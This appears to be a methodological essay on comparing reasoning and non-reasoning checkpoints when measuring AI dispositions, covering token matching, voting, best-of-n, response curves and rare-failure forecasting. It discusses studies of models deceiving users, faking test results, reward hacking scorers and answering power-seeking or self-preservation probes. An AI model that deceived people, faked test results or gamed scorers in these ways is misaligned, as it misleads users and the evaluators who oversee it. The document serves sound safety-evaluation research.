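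A divergence within the bound can still change a disposition greatly. Moving a behaviour from 30% to 100% requires a divergence of only log(1/0.3), or 1.20, which is below the bound of 1.84 for 16 samples. So an evaluator can't cite the bound as evidence that selection left the disposition roughly intact.

Using more samples can also make the selected answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a threshold beyond which the scorer's ratings keep rising while the true quality falls, because selection increasingly favors answers that the scorer overrates. When an evaluator uses best-of-n to match compute, the length of the reasoning checkpoint's output determines n, so n can exceed this threshold.

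*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably prevents this kind of reward hacking under its assumptions. It also shows that well-tuned best-of-n is good at producing answers that win pairwise comparisons. Neither version is a neutral measure of a checkpoint, because both still select answers according to the scorer's ratings.

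### Free text and agent runs

Free-text answers rarely match exactly, so the simplest alternative to self-consistency is to label each output for the behaviour and count the labels. This can give a different result from a vote on the answers themselves. Suppose a checkpoint tells the same lie 40% of the time and gives each of three different honest answers 20% of the time. With enough samples, the lie wins a vote on answers, but the "honest" label wins a vote on labels by 60% to 40%.

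Another option is to ask the checkpoint to merge its answers. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, tested this "summary" method against one long chain and against voting, using three reasoning models. With a total of 24,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 66.7% of AIME 2024 problems with one chain, 63.3% by voting over three chains, and 80% by summarising three. The summary's lead over the single chain is only four problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. The researchers suspect that answer-extraction errors lowered the voting scores.

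Merging drafts adds a decision to a test of dispositions. If two drafts hide a failed test and one admits it, the model writing the summary can keep or remove the admission. The evaluator would then measure how the checkpoint edits drafts, which may differ from how it behaves when it first attempts the task. The summary call also uses tokens, and because it can build on the earlier answers, the compute is no longer purely parallel.

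Agent runs are even harder to combine, because two runs may edit different files and there is no way to average the resulting programs. The evaluator can label each run, but needs to start each one from a fresh copy of the environment. If the agents acted on a live system, anything deleted by a minority of runs would stay deleted regardless of the vote.

Voting may help little even when agents produce short answers that can match exactly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but covered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

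A filter that keeps only cases where all runs agree would badly distort the measured rate of a disposition. If an agent misbehaves in 30% of runs, all three runs will misbehave 2.7% of the time and all three will behave well 34.3% of the time. The filter keeps only these 37% of cases and discards those in which behaviour varied, so the measured rate is 2.7/37, or about 7%, roughly a quarter of the true rate.

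### How extra samples became a standard baseline

The argument for giving the simpler method more samples comes from research on accuracy. In 2024, researchers were proposing elaborate prompting strategies that used many model calls, but often compared them with a single answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* tested seven strategies on five data sets and argued that each should have to beat a baseline with the same budget.

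In the main comparison, each method could use at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 independent answers. Multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model respond to one another, used six agents over three rounds, or 18 queries. Reflexion, in which a model criticises and revises its own attempts, used ten attempts and nine reflections. Self-consistency beat both other methods on every data set except HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where it did about as well.

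The researchers think debate fell behind partly because each round made the agents' answers more alike, so they could converge on the same mistake. Independent samples stayed varied. The result had exceptions. For example, GPT-4 did much better on a number puzzle when it searched through a tree of partial solutions, even after the researchers accounted for the extra compute. These models are now old, but the principle of comparing methods at equal budgets still holds. However, the paper compares ways of running the same model, so it doesn't establish that extra samples can replace reasoning training.

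In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing that. They drew 256 samples per question from five non-reasoning models and 100 from the reasoning models, mainly on mathematics and science problems. Even with 256 samples, the non-reasoning models were less accurate than the reasoning models. For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct stayed below R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. At very small budgets, though, the non-reasoning models could be the better choice.

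The researchers call this plateau a "reasoning floor". The binomial model explains it for majority voting. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more samples increase its chance of winning the vote. A non-reasoning checkpoint's accuracy can therefore rise only until it solves every problem on which the right answer is its most likely answer.

A better way of choosing a final answer from the samples might raise the plateau. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test trained scorers, which they say might help non-reasoning models catch up. In their best-of-n runs, the model graded each of its own answers three times on a scale from −100 to 100, which generally did worse than voting. Grading also uses compute, so an evaluator who matches tokens has to include the grading output.

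*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* tests another way to combine samples, which is to take a vote among only the shortest answers. Using this rule in a test of dispositions would introduce selection by length.

### Whether the plateau applies to dispositions

The limit on accuracy applies to dispositions only where the behaviour requires ability. If a non-reasoning checkpoint can't build a working exploit, its rate of successful cheating over 256 attempts is zero under every combining rule. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, the expected average over 256 attempts is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success is 23%.

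No such plateau exists for behaviour that requires little ability, such as accepting praise for someone else's work. A majority vote could make the non-reasoning checkpoint look better or worse than the reasoning one, depending on which response is more common on each prompt.

The finding that parallel samples can't replace a long chain probably does carry over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning models eventually fell to the non-reasoning models' level when their reasoning was cut off early. This suggests that much of their advantage depends on the chain they write at run time. A behavioural gap that remains after matching total tokens could therefore come from the longer chain rather than a changed inclination.

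### *Think Before You Lie*

Longer deliberation and repeated sampling can both affect honesty scores, but differently. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tests both with everyday dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the model must recommend either giving the colleague credit or accepting the praise. The user loses a raise of $1,000 to $100,000 by telling the truth.

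The researchers first measured the probabilities the model gave to options A and B immediately after the dilemma. They then asked it to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or without a stated length, and measured the probabilities again. The main experiments used instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models that had not been trained to write reasoning traces, so the results show how longer deliberation affects non-reasoning checkpoints with their weights unchanged.

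When answering immediately, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though less often when honesty meant giving up more. Deliberating first made them more honest, and deliberating longer generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, also became more honest when it reasoned, but its honesty was almost the same at low, medium and high effort.

The content of the reasoning explained only part of this. The researchers removed the end of each Gemma 3 27B trace, which revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. It was right for about 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which is close to chance. Many of the traces read like balanced lists of arguments for both options. A second test used the first 1,000 words of each trace, which sometimes included the decision. Accuracy was still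 lower on deceptive outcomes (70% to 81%) than on honest ones (93% to 99%).

For the resampling test, the researchers drew five reasoning traces per dilemma at temperature 1. They grouped the dilemmas by the first recommendation and checked how often the other four differed from it. Deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones far more often than the reverse, across models, data sets and reasoning lengths. Rewording the dilemma or adding random noise to the model's activations while it reasoned had a similar effect.

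Yuan and colleagues propose that deception is "metastable", meaning it occupies smaller or less connected regions of the model's internal states, so small disturbances push the model back towards honesty. If so, deliberation helps partly by moving the model through many states, regardless of which arguments it writes.

The resampling result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If p is the deception rate on one dilemma, the chance that a first sample is deceptive and a second is honest is p(1 − p). The chance of the opposite order is the same. Let F be the average of p(1 − p) over all dilemmas, and p̄ the average deception rate. The flip rates are then

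- F/p̄ for answers that start deceptive
- F/(1 − p̄) for answers that start honest

If 20% of answers are deceptive on average, independent resampling will flip deceptive answers four times as often as honest ones, however the rates vary between dilemmas. Any minority behaviour would show this asymmetry, with or without an unstable internal state.

Other tests support the metastability explanation more directly. The researchers moved gradually between the internal states of two traces that led to the same answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer's probability stayed above 50% along all 192 honest paths but only 161 of the 192 deceptive ones. In Qwen3 4B, it stayed above 50% along every path until the researchers added noise, and the difference between honest and deceptive paths was then small. The study measures which option a model recommends, which may not match how it would act under pressure.

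### How voting can make a checkpoint look more honest

Whatever the explanation for the flips, they can make a voted score misleading. If most deceptive answers come from dilemmas where the checkpoint is usually honest, the other samples outvote them. In this hypothetical set, deception averages 20%:

| Share of dilemmas | Deception rate in single answers | Rate after a vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
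| 60% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 98% |
| All | 20% | 13% |

Here deceptive answers flip 54% of the time and honest ones 13%. Voting lowers measured deception from 20% to 13%, and more samples would lower it towards 10%. Voting doesn't make the checkpoint itself more honest, and a user who asks a question once still has a 20% chance of getting a deceptive answer.

Voting may not reduce deception even when deceptive answers flip more often than honest ones. In the earlier set with deception rates of 10% and 70%, deceptive answers flip 43% of the time and honest ones 19%, yet voting leaves deception at 30%. An evaluator therefore needs the deception rate on each prompt to predict the effect of a vote. In Ri and colleagues' 32-sample refusal comparison, majority labels could similarly hide or exaggerate changes in the underlying refusal rate.

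Voting could hide a real benefit of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning checkpoint deceives in 13% of its single answers, while the non-reasoning checkpoint deceives in 20% of its single answers but only 13% of the time after voting across its samples. The evaluator would report no difference at equal compute, even though a single answer from the reasoning checkpoint is more likely to be honest than a single answer from the non-reasoning one.

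### When "at least one" is the right measure

Counting any occurrence makes sense when a single failure could cause serious harm, such as giving someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for estimating this risk. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

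1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The risk of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. With 1,000 queries that each have a 0.1% chance of failure, that risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also measure the highest failure probability of any query, and the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. These measures distinguish a small chance of failure across many prompts from a particular prompt that reliably causes failure.

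Most very dangerous queries won't appear in a small test, so the method extrapolates. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a much larger set. In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

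They also tested multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and a model copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 system prompts. The average error in the highest predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical model. The question sets were small and synthetic, and the answers may not predict behaviour in open-ended tasks. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and its forecasts depend heavily on the few highest scores.

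A fair comparison of two checkpoints that will serve the same users gives both the same number of attempts, even though the reasoning checkpoint will use more compute. If both fail in 5% of answers, the chance of at least one failure is 5% with one attempt and 64% with 20. Comparing 20 short answers with one long chain would make the non-reasoning checkpoint look almost 13 times as dangerous because it had more chances to fail. Unequal attempts make sense only if the non-reasoning checkpoint would produce 20 times as many answers in use, for example in a system that spends a fixed token budget on repeated attempts.

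### Which checkpoint extra samples favour

The earlier pair of checkpoints show how the result depends on the combining rule. The non-reasoning checkpoint fakes test results on 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, and the reasoning checkpoint on 2% and 48%. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the rates are:

| Combining rule | Non-reasoning, 20 answers | Reasoning, one chain | Reasoning, 20 chains |
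|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 0.01% | 25% | 17% |
| At least one | 66% | 25% | 67% |
| Best-of-20 | about 0% to 66% | 25% | about 0% to 67% |

At equal tokens, voting favours the non-reasoning checkpoint, though it would favour the reasoning checkpoint if the non-reasoning one usually faked. Counting a task as faked when at least one sample is a fake favours the reasoning checkpoint, which has fewer chances to fake. Best-of-20 can favour either, depending on the scorer. Drawing 20 samples from both gives them the same number of chances, but the "at least one" rates are then 66% and 67%, which hides a large difference between the checkpoints' ordinary answers, because almost every batch on a hard task contains a fake.

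The number of samples also depends on how the evaluator matches tokens. The reasoning checkpoint writes twice as much as the non-reasoning one on easy tasks and 29 times as much on hard ones. Matching each type of task separately would allow two samples on easy tasks and 29 on hard ones, which lowers the "at least one" rate from 66% to 52% but leaves the average at 10%.

Averaging the samples is the best choice for a claim about how training changed a disposition, with enough samples from both checkpoints to make the error small. The evaluator should still report that the chains differ in length, because repeated sampling doesn't remove that difference. Voting and best-of-n are better suited to testing a product that will use them, and the test should use the same vote or scorer as the product.

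## Comparing checkpoints over a range of budgets

Each matching rule so far sets one amount of compute for each checkpoint and compares the two resulting rates. The result can depend on the amount, so an evaluator learns more by testing each checkpoint at several amounts. A response curve plots the measured rate of a behaviour against inference compute, measured here as realised length in tokens. Plotting both checkpoints' curves shows at which lengths they differ, in which direction, and where one of them has no data.

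### Four answers from one pair of checkpoints

In this constructed example, an evaluator measures an unwanted behaviour in two checkpoints at up to three lengths:

| Average tokens | Reasoning checkpoint | Non-reasoning checkpoint | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 12% (natural length) | −2 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 13% | +1 |
| 8,000 | 22% (natural length) | not measured | unknown |

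At 500 tokens the reasoning checkpoint looks slightly better than the non-reasoning one, and at 2,000 it looks slightly worse. At their natural lengths, 8,000 tokens for the reasoning checkpoint and 500 for the non-reasoning one, the reasoning checkpoint is 10 points worse. The evaluator could also use about 8,000 tokens to sample 15 short answers from the non-reasoning checkpoint and take a majority vote. If that checkpoint shows the behaviour 12% of the time on every prompt, the majority answer almost never shows it, and the difference grows to about 22 points.

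A paper could therefore use correct measurements of the same two checkpoints to claim that reasoning training reduced the behaviour, barely changed it, nearly doubled it, or created it from almost nothing.

The two small differences may also be noise. With 1,000 independent answers per cell and rates near 12%, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 2.8 points, so neither the −2 nor the +1 point difference is distinguishable from zero. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 8,000 answers per cell.

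### Where both curves exist

The region of overlap is the range of realised lengths at which the evaluator has observed both checkpoints on the same prompts, with nearly all outputs finished. In the example it runs from 500 to 2,000 tokens. Within it, the evaluator can estimate the difference at equal length:

D(L) = r₁(L) − r₀(L)

where r₁ is the reasoning checkpoint's curve and r₀ is the other's. D changes sign at about 1,500 tokens if the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, or about 1,300 if the length axis is logarithmic.

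Outside the overlap, the evaluator can't say how the checkpoints would compare at equal length. The reasoning checkpoint shows the behaviour 22% of the time with 8,000 tokens, but the non-reasoning checkpoint might do the same if it could reason for that long. Extending the non-reasoning checkpoint's line from 12% and 13% gives 17% at 8,000 tokens on an ordinary axis and 14% on a logarithmic one. Extending the reasoning checkpoint's line from its first two points in the same way predicts 30% or 18%, and neither matches the measured 22%. Close curves at short lengths also don't show that training has no effect at long ones.

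The range of budgets that suits both checkpoints can be narrow even when both are reasoning models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, six models tested without a tight limit averaged between 4,844 tokens (Gemini 3 Flash) and 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus). A budget of 4,096 tokens is 85% of Gemini's average and 23% of Qwen's, so it would barely shorten Gemini's reasoning but would remove most of Qwen's.

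The two checkpoints also need to finish the same prompts. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models at seven token limits from 64 to 4,096. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, led gpt-oss-20b by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 512 tokens gpt-oss-20b was ahead, and at 4,096 it scored 94.9%. But the limits cut off some models' outputs far more often than others'. On graduate-level science questions at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B failed to finish 59.7% of its outputs, while Llama 3.3 failed to finish only 0.5%.

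They therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions that all four models had finished. On the MATH-500 benchmark at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B then replaced gpt-oss-20b as the leader. The restriction makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves mostly easy questions. Only 71 of the 198 science questions remained, and gpt-oss-20b scored 85.9% on those, compared with 51.0% on the full set.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from right to wrong at some higher limit even when the outputs were complete. They call this overthinking, but they used greedy decoding and describe changing only the limit. Raising the limit can't alter an output that has already ended, so small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause. A dip in a response curve may therefore be noise, and the evaluator should repeat the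 runs at each budget before trying to explain the dip.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied the same restriction to harmful requests. Turning thinking on in Qwen3 raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Some outputs had no final answer, so the researchers also compared only the prompts that a model had answered in both modes. The share still rose by 1.7 to 9.2 points, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the increase.

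Latif and colleagues kept this test separate from their comparison of checkpoints. On one set of harmful requests, the final Olmo 3 7B Think model gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time and the Instruct model 3.9%. They warn that the two branches differ in training data and objectives. The 3.7-point gap is also within the range that thinking alone produced in Qwen3, so longer reasoning could explain all of it. Measuring response curves for the Olmo pair would test this.

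### Splitting the natural-length difference

Where the curves overlap, an evaluator can divide the difference at natural lengths into a part due to longer reasoning and a part that remains at equal length. In the constructed example:

+10 = (22 − 10) + (10 − 12)

The first bracket is the reasoning checkpoint's gain from 500 to 8,000 tokens, which is +12 points. The second is the difference between the two checkpoints at 500 tokens, which is −2 points. On this split, longer reasoning accounts for more than the whole 10-point increase.

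The split depends on whose curve the evaluator uses for the effect of length. Using the non-reasoning checkpoint's curve requires its rate at 8,000 tokens, which lies outside the overlap. If that rate were 14%, the result would be very different:

+10 = (14 − 12) + (22 − 14)

Longer reasoning now accounts for only 2 points, and 8 remain at equal length. Both calculations are valid, but they disagree because training made the behaviour more sensitive to length. The same extra tokens add 12 points in the reasoning checkpoint and 2 in the non-reasoning one. An evaluator who compares the checkpoints at 2,000 tokens can avoid the guess by following the non-reasoning curve up to that length and the reasoning curve after it. This attributes 9 points to length (1 up to 2,000 tokens and 8 beyond) and 1 point to the difference between the checkpoints at equal length.

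The specification-gaming comparison of four checkpoint pairs can't be split this way, because it has only one rate per checkpoint in each environment.

Training itself affects answer length. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) looked at problems that a model already solved in every sampled attempt when training began. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same base made the answers to those problems longer. The paper's explanation is that practice on hard problems makes the model more likely to write words that start further reasoning, even on easy ones.

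If training lengthens a model's reasoning and longer reasoning increases a behaviour, then training caused that increase too. Comparing checkpoints at equal reasoning length tests only whether training would have changed the behaviour if it had not changed the length. A developer might care about the distinction because limiting the model's reasoning could remove the part of the change due to length, but not the rest.

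### Measuring a curve

The horizontal axis should show the reasoning length a model actually produced, as in the tests by Gema and colleagues. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) put token budgets in the prompts of two Qwen3 models. A request for 256 tokens produced 433, while with large budgets the models reasoned less than the budget allowed. Accuracy stayed flat across the range. Plotting accuracy against the requested budgets would suggest that extra reasoning doesn't help, even though the models mostly did no extra reasoning.

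*ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found a similar problem with budgets set as limits. At its medium setting, models used 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, only 7% to 20% of the limit. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the limit eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, added 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families.

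A budget can also be a share of each trace's natural length, as in the refusal tests by Ri and colleagues. This works well for following one checkpoint through its own reasoning. Comparing two checkpoints requires converting the shares to tokens, since 20% of the natural length is 1,600 tokens for the constructed reasoning checkpoint and 100 for the other.

The least compute-intensive way to draw a curve is to cut one long trace at several points. *LLM Complexity* (2026) generated a single trace of 16,000 tokens per problem, cut it at budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asked for an answer at each cut. With cuts every 1,000 tokens, separate runs for each budget would take 136,000 reasoning tokens per problem. Reusing one trace also prevents random differences between traces from showing up as effects of length. But one unlucky trace shifts every later point for that problem, so measuring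 a disposition still takes several traces per prompt. Forcing the model to answer at each cut can also distort its answers.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares trained checkpoints at five token limits from 2,048 to 16,384, though only on accuracy. It uses three sizes of Qwen3, each trained with the paper's own method, CARE, and separately with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. At tight limits, CARE mostly matched or beat GRPO, and its lead tended to shrink as the limit rose. On HMMT 2026, a mathematics competition, CARE led at all five limits and all three sizes. Testing only at 16,384 tokens would have missed much of the difference on the other benchmarks.

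### A reversal within one set of weights

The sign change in the constructed example also occurs in real models. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how long models think and recorded how they read the words "some" and "or". In one item, a speaker says that some boys play, and the model must say whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. "Yes" is the everyday reading, and "no" is the strictly logical one. Both are permissible, so the share of everyday readings behaves like a disposition.

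The researchers separate changes of mode from changes of budget. They treat switching on Qwen3's thinking or raising the effort of gpt-oss as changes of mode, because these also change the template or system prompt. To change only the budget, they keep the weights and template fixed and stop the thinking block after 64 to 2,048 tokens, or let it end naturally under a cap of 8,192. They base their claims about the amount of thinking on the budget changes, and plot the results with the actual token counts.

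For Qwen3-8B, the share of everyday readings changed as follows, relative to thinking off:

| Thinking | "some" (points) | "or" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| Stopped at 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| Stopped at 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Natural length | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A researcher who tested "some" only at 128 tokens would conclude that thinking makes this model interpret the word more like an ordinary listener, while testing only at natural length would lead to the opposite conclusion. Cutting the model's finished traces short gave the same pattern. On a larger set of 300 items, the share of everyday readings of "some" rose from 35.8% with no reasoning to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the reasoning.

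The choice of non-thinking baseline also matters. When Kou and colleagues replaced Qwen3's own off switch with a manually added empty thinking block, the natural-length effect on "some" grew from −28.2 to −39.7 points. The same shift in the baseline would turn the +5.1 at 512 tokens into about −6. The 59-point fall between 128 and 1,024 tokens doesn't depend on the baseline, which is a good reason to rely on changes between budgets. How thinking was stopped mattered much less. Replacing Qwen3's standard stop phrase, which mentions limited time, with a bare end marker moved the result at 1,024 tokens only from −21.8 to −24.4.

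The main test had only 26 to 33 items per word, so the 95% interval for the −28.2 estimate is wide, from −41.0 to −16.7. On 300 items, the estimate was −37.7, with an interval from −42.1 to −33.3. For these intervals, the researchers resampled the items 10,000 times, kept all the answers to each item together, and recalculated the difference each time. The same method is right for dispositions, because ten answers to one prompt give little information about other prompts, and treating them as ten independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

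Cutting traces early can leave gaps in a curve. For Qwen3.5-9B, 1,163 of 1,800 traces for "some" produced an invalid answer at one or more cuts, and the researchers dropped them. The resulting trajectories describe only the other 637 traces, which may not be typical.

Of 40 open models, 30 read at least one of the two words more literally with natural thinking, and four moved the other way. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direction depended on the answer format. The sweep over many budgets covers far fewer models, so the early rise is less well established than the final fall. Qwen3-32B, for instance, showed only the fall.

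Run-time thinking could explain much of the gap that Ozeki and colleagues found between Qwen's Thinking and Instruct models on logic problems. Both are updates of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which turning thinking on lowered the everyday reading by 28.2 points for "some" and 39.4 for "or", with no change in the weights. It is a weaker explanation for the Olmo pair, since the corresponding changes in Olmo 3 32B Think were 11.5 points and 1 point. The tasks differ, so the sizes of these changes don't apply directly to the logic problems.

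Kou and colleagues also followed the smaller Olmo 3 7B Think through its training. When it answered without thinking, the everyday reading of "some" fell from 53.8% after preference training to 32.1% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stage, the effect of thinking shrank from −32.1 points to almost nothing. These figures come from different measurements and can't be added directly, but they suggest that the gap between the two checkpoints is large without thinking and much smaller, or even reversed, when each thinks for its natural length.

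### Epoch AI's split of the gain from reasoning

Almost a year after OpenAI introduced o1, the research organisation Epoch AI split the gain from reasoning models into the part due to training and the part due to longer thinking. It measured the improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more pretraining compute the non-reasoning model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. To calculate this, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, read off the compute at the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the non-reasoning model's compute.

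The gain was roughly 9 times for o1 and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. The central estimate across models and benchmarks was about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

Epoch AI used two Claude models to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning. It attributed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking to longer reasoning. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

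The method follows the later checkpoint's curve, as the first split in the constructed example does. Epoch AI says that both the total and the split depend on the budget. If a larger budget raised the factor from longer thinking to 10 and left the training factor at 3.2, the total would be 32. Training's share, measured on a logarithmic scale, would then fall from a half to a third without any change in the weights.

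The training part of the split also compares outputs of different lengths. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Some of the effect attributed to training may therefore come from longer output. The analysis also assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms. A similar split for a disposition would also require measuring the later checkpoint without extended thinking, and one of the parts could be negative.

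### Matching rules for different questions

A reader can judge a comparison only if the evaluator reports what the models did as well as the settings. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) does this with three figures for Qwen3-8B answering grade-school mathematics with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens: the accuracy (87.0%), the average output (147 tokens) and the share of outputs that hit the limit (11.5%). The thinking mode scored lower even with twice that limit and tokens reserved for the answer, so an equal maximum favoured the mode that finished sooner.

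Every comparison in the table below needs the actual output lengths of both checkpoints, the truncation rate, the settings sent and an uncertainty estimate that groups answers by prompt. The last column lists what else to report.

| Question | Suitable matching rule | Main bias | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will each checkpoint behave in ordinary use? | None; each runs at its own default | Mixes the effect of longer output with other changes | Date, and the host if a vendor runs the model |
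| Did training change the behaviour at equal length? | Response curves over shared realised lengths | Unfamiliar lengths can distort either checkpoint | Region of overlap, share of forced answers |
| How much of the natural gap comes from longer reasoning? | Several budgets on each checkpoint, then a split | Result depends on whose curve measures length | Both splits, or the one that the data allow |
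| Does the gap remain without a thinking block? | Reasoning off in both | Off mode may be unfamiliar, and reasoning can move into the answer | How reasoning was switched off, refusals |
| How do models from different vendors compare? | Similar measured reasoning tokens | Favours concise reasoning where more reasoning helps | Label sent, tokens returned, missing counts |
| Which checkpoint suits a product with a fixed budget for repeated answers? | Equal tokens, FLOPs or price, using the product's own sampling | A vote or scorer can hide or multiply the behaviour | Combining rule, number of samples, average before combining |
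| Which is safer under a deadline? | Equal elapsed time on the hardware that the product will use | Slow generation can hide late misbehaviour | Hardware, server load, reason each run ended |
| How likely is at least one serious failure among many users? | Equal number of attempts | Leaves compute unequal | Number of attempts, rate for a single answer |
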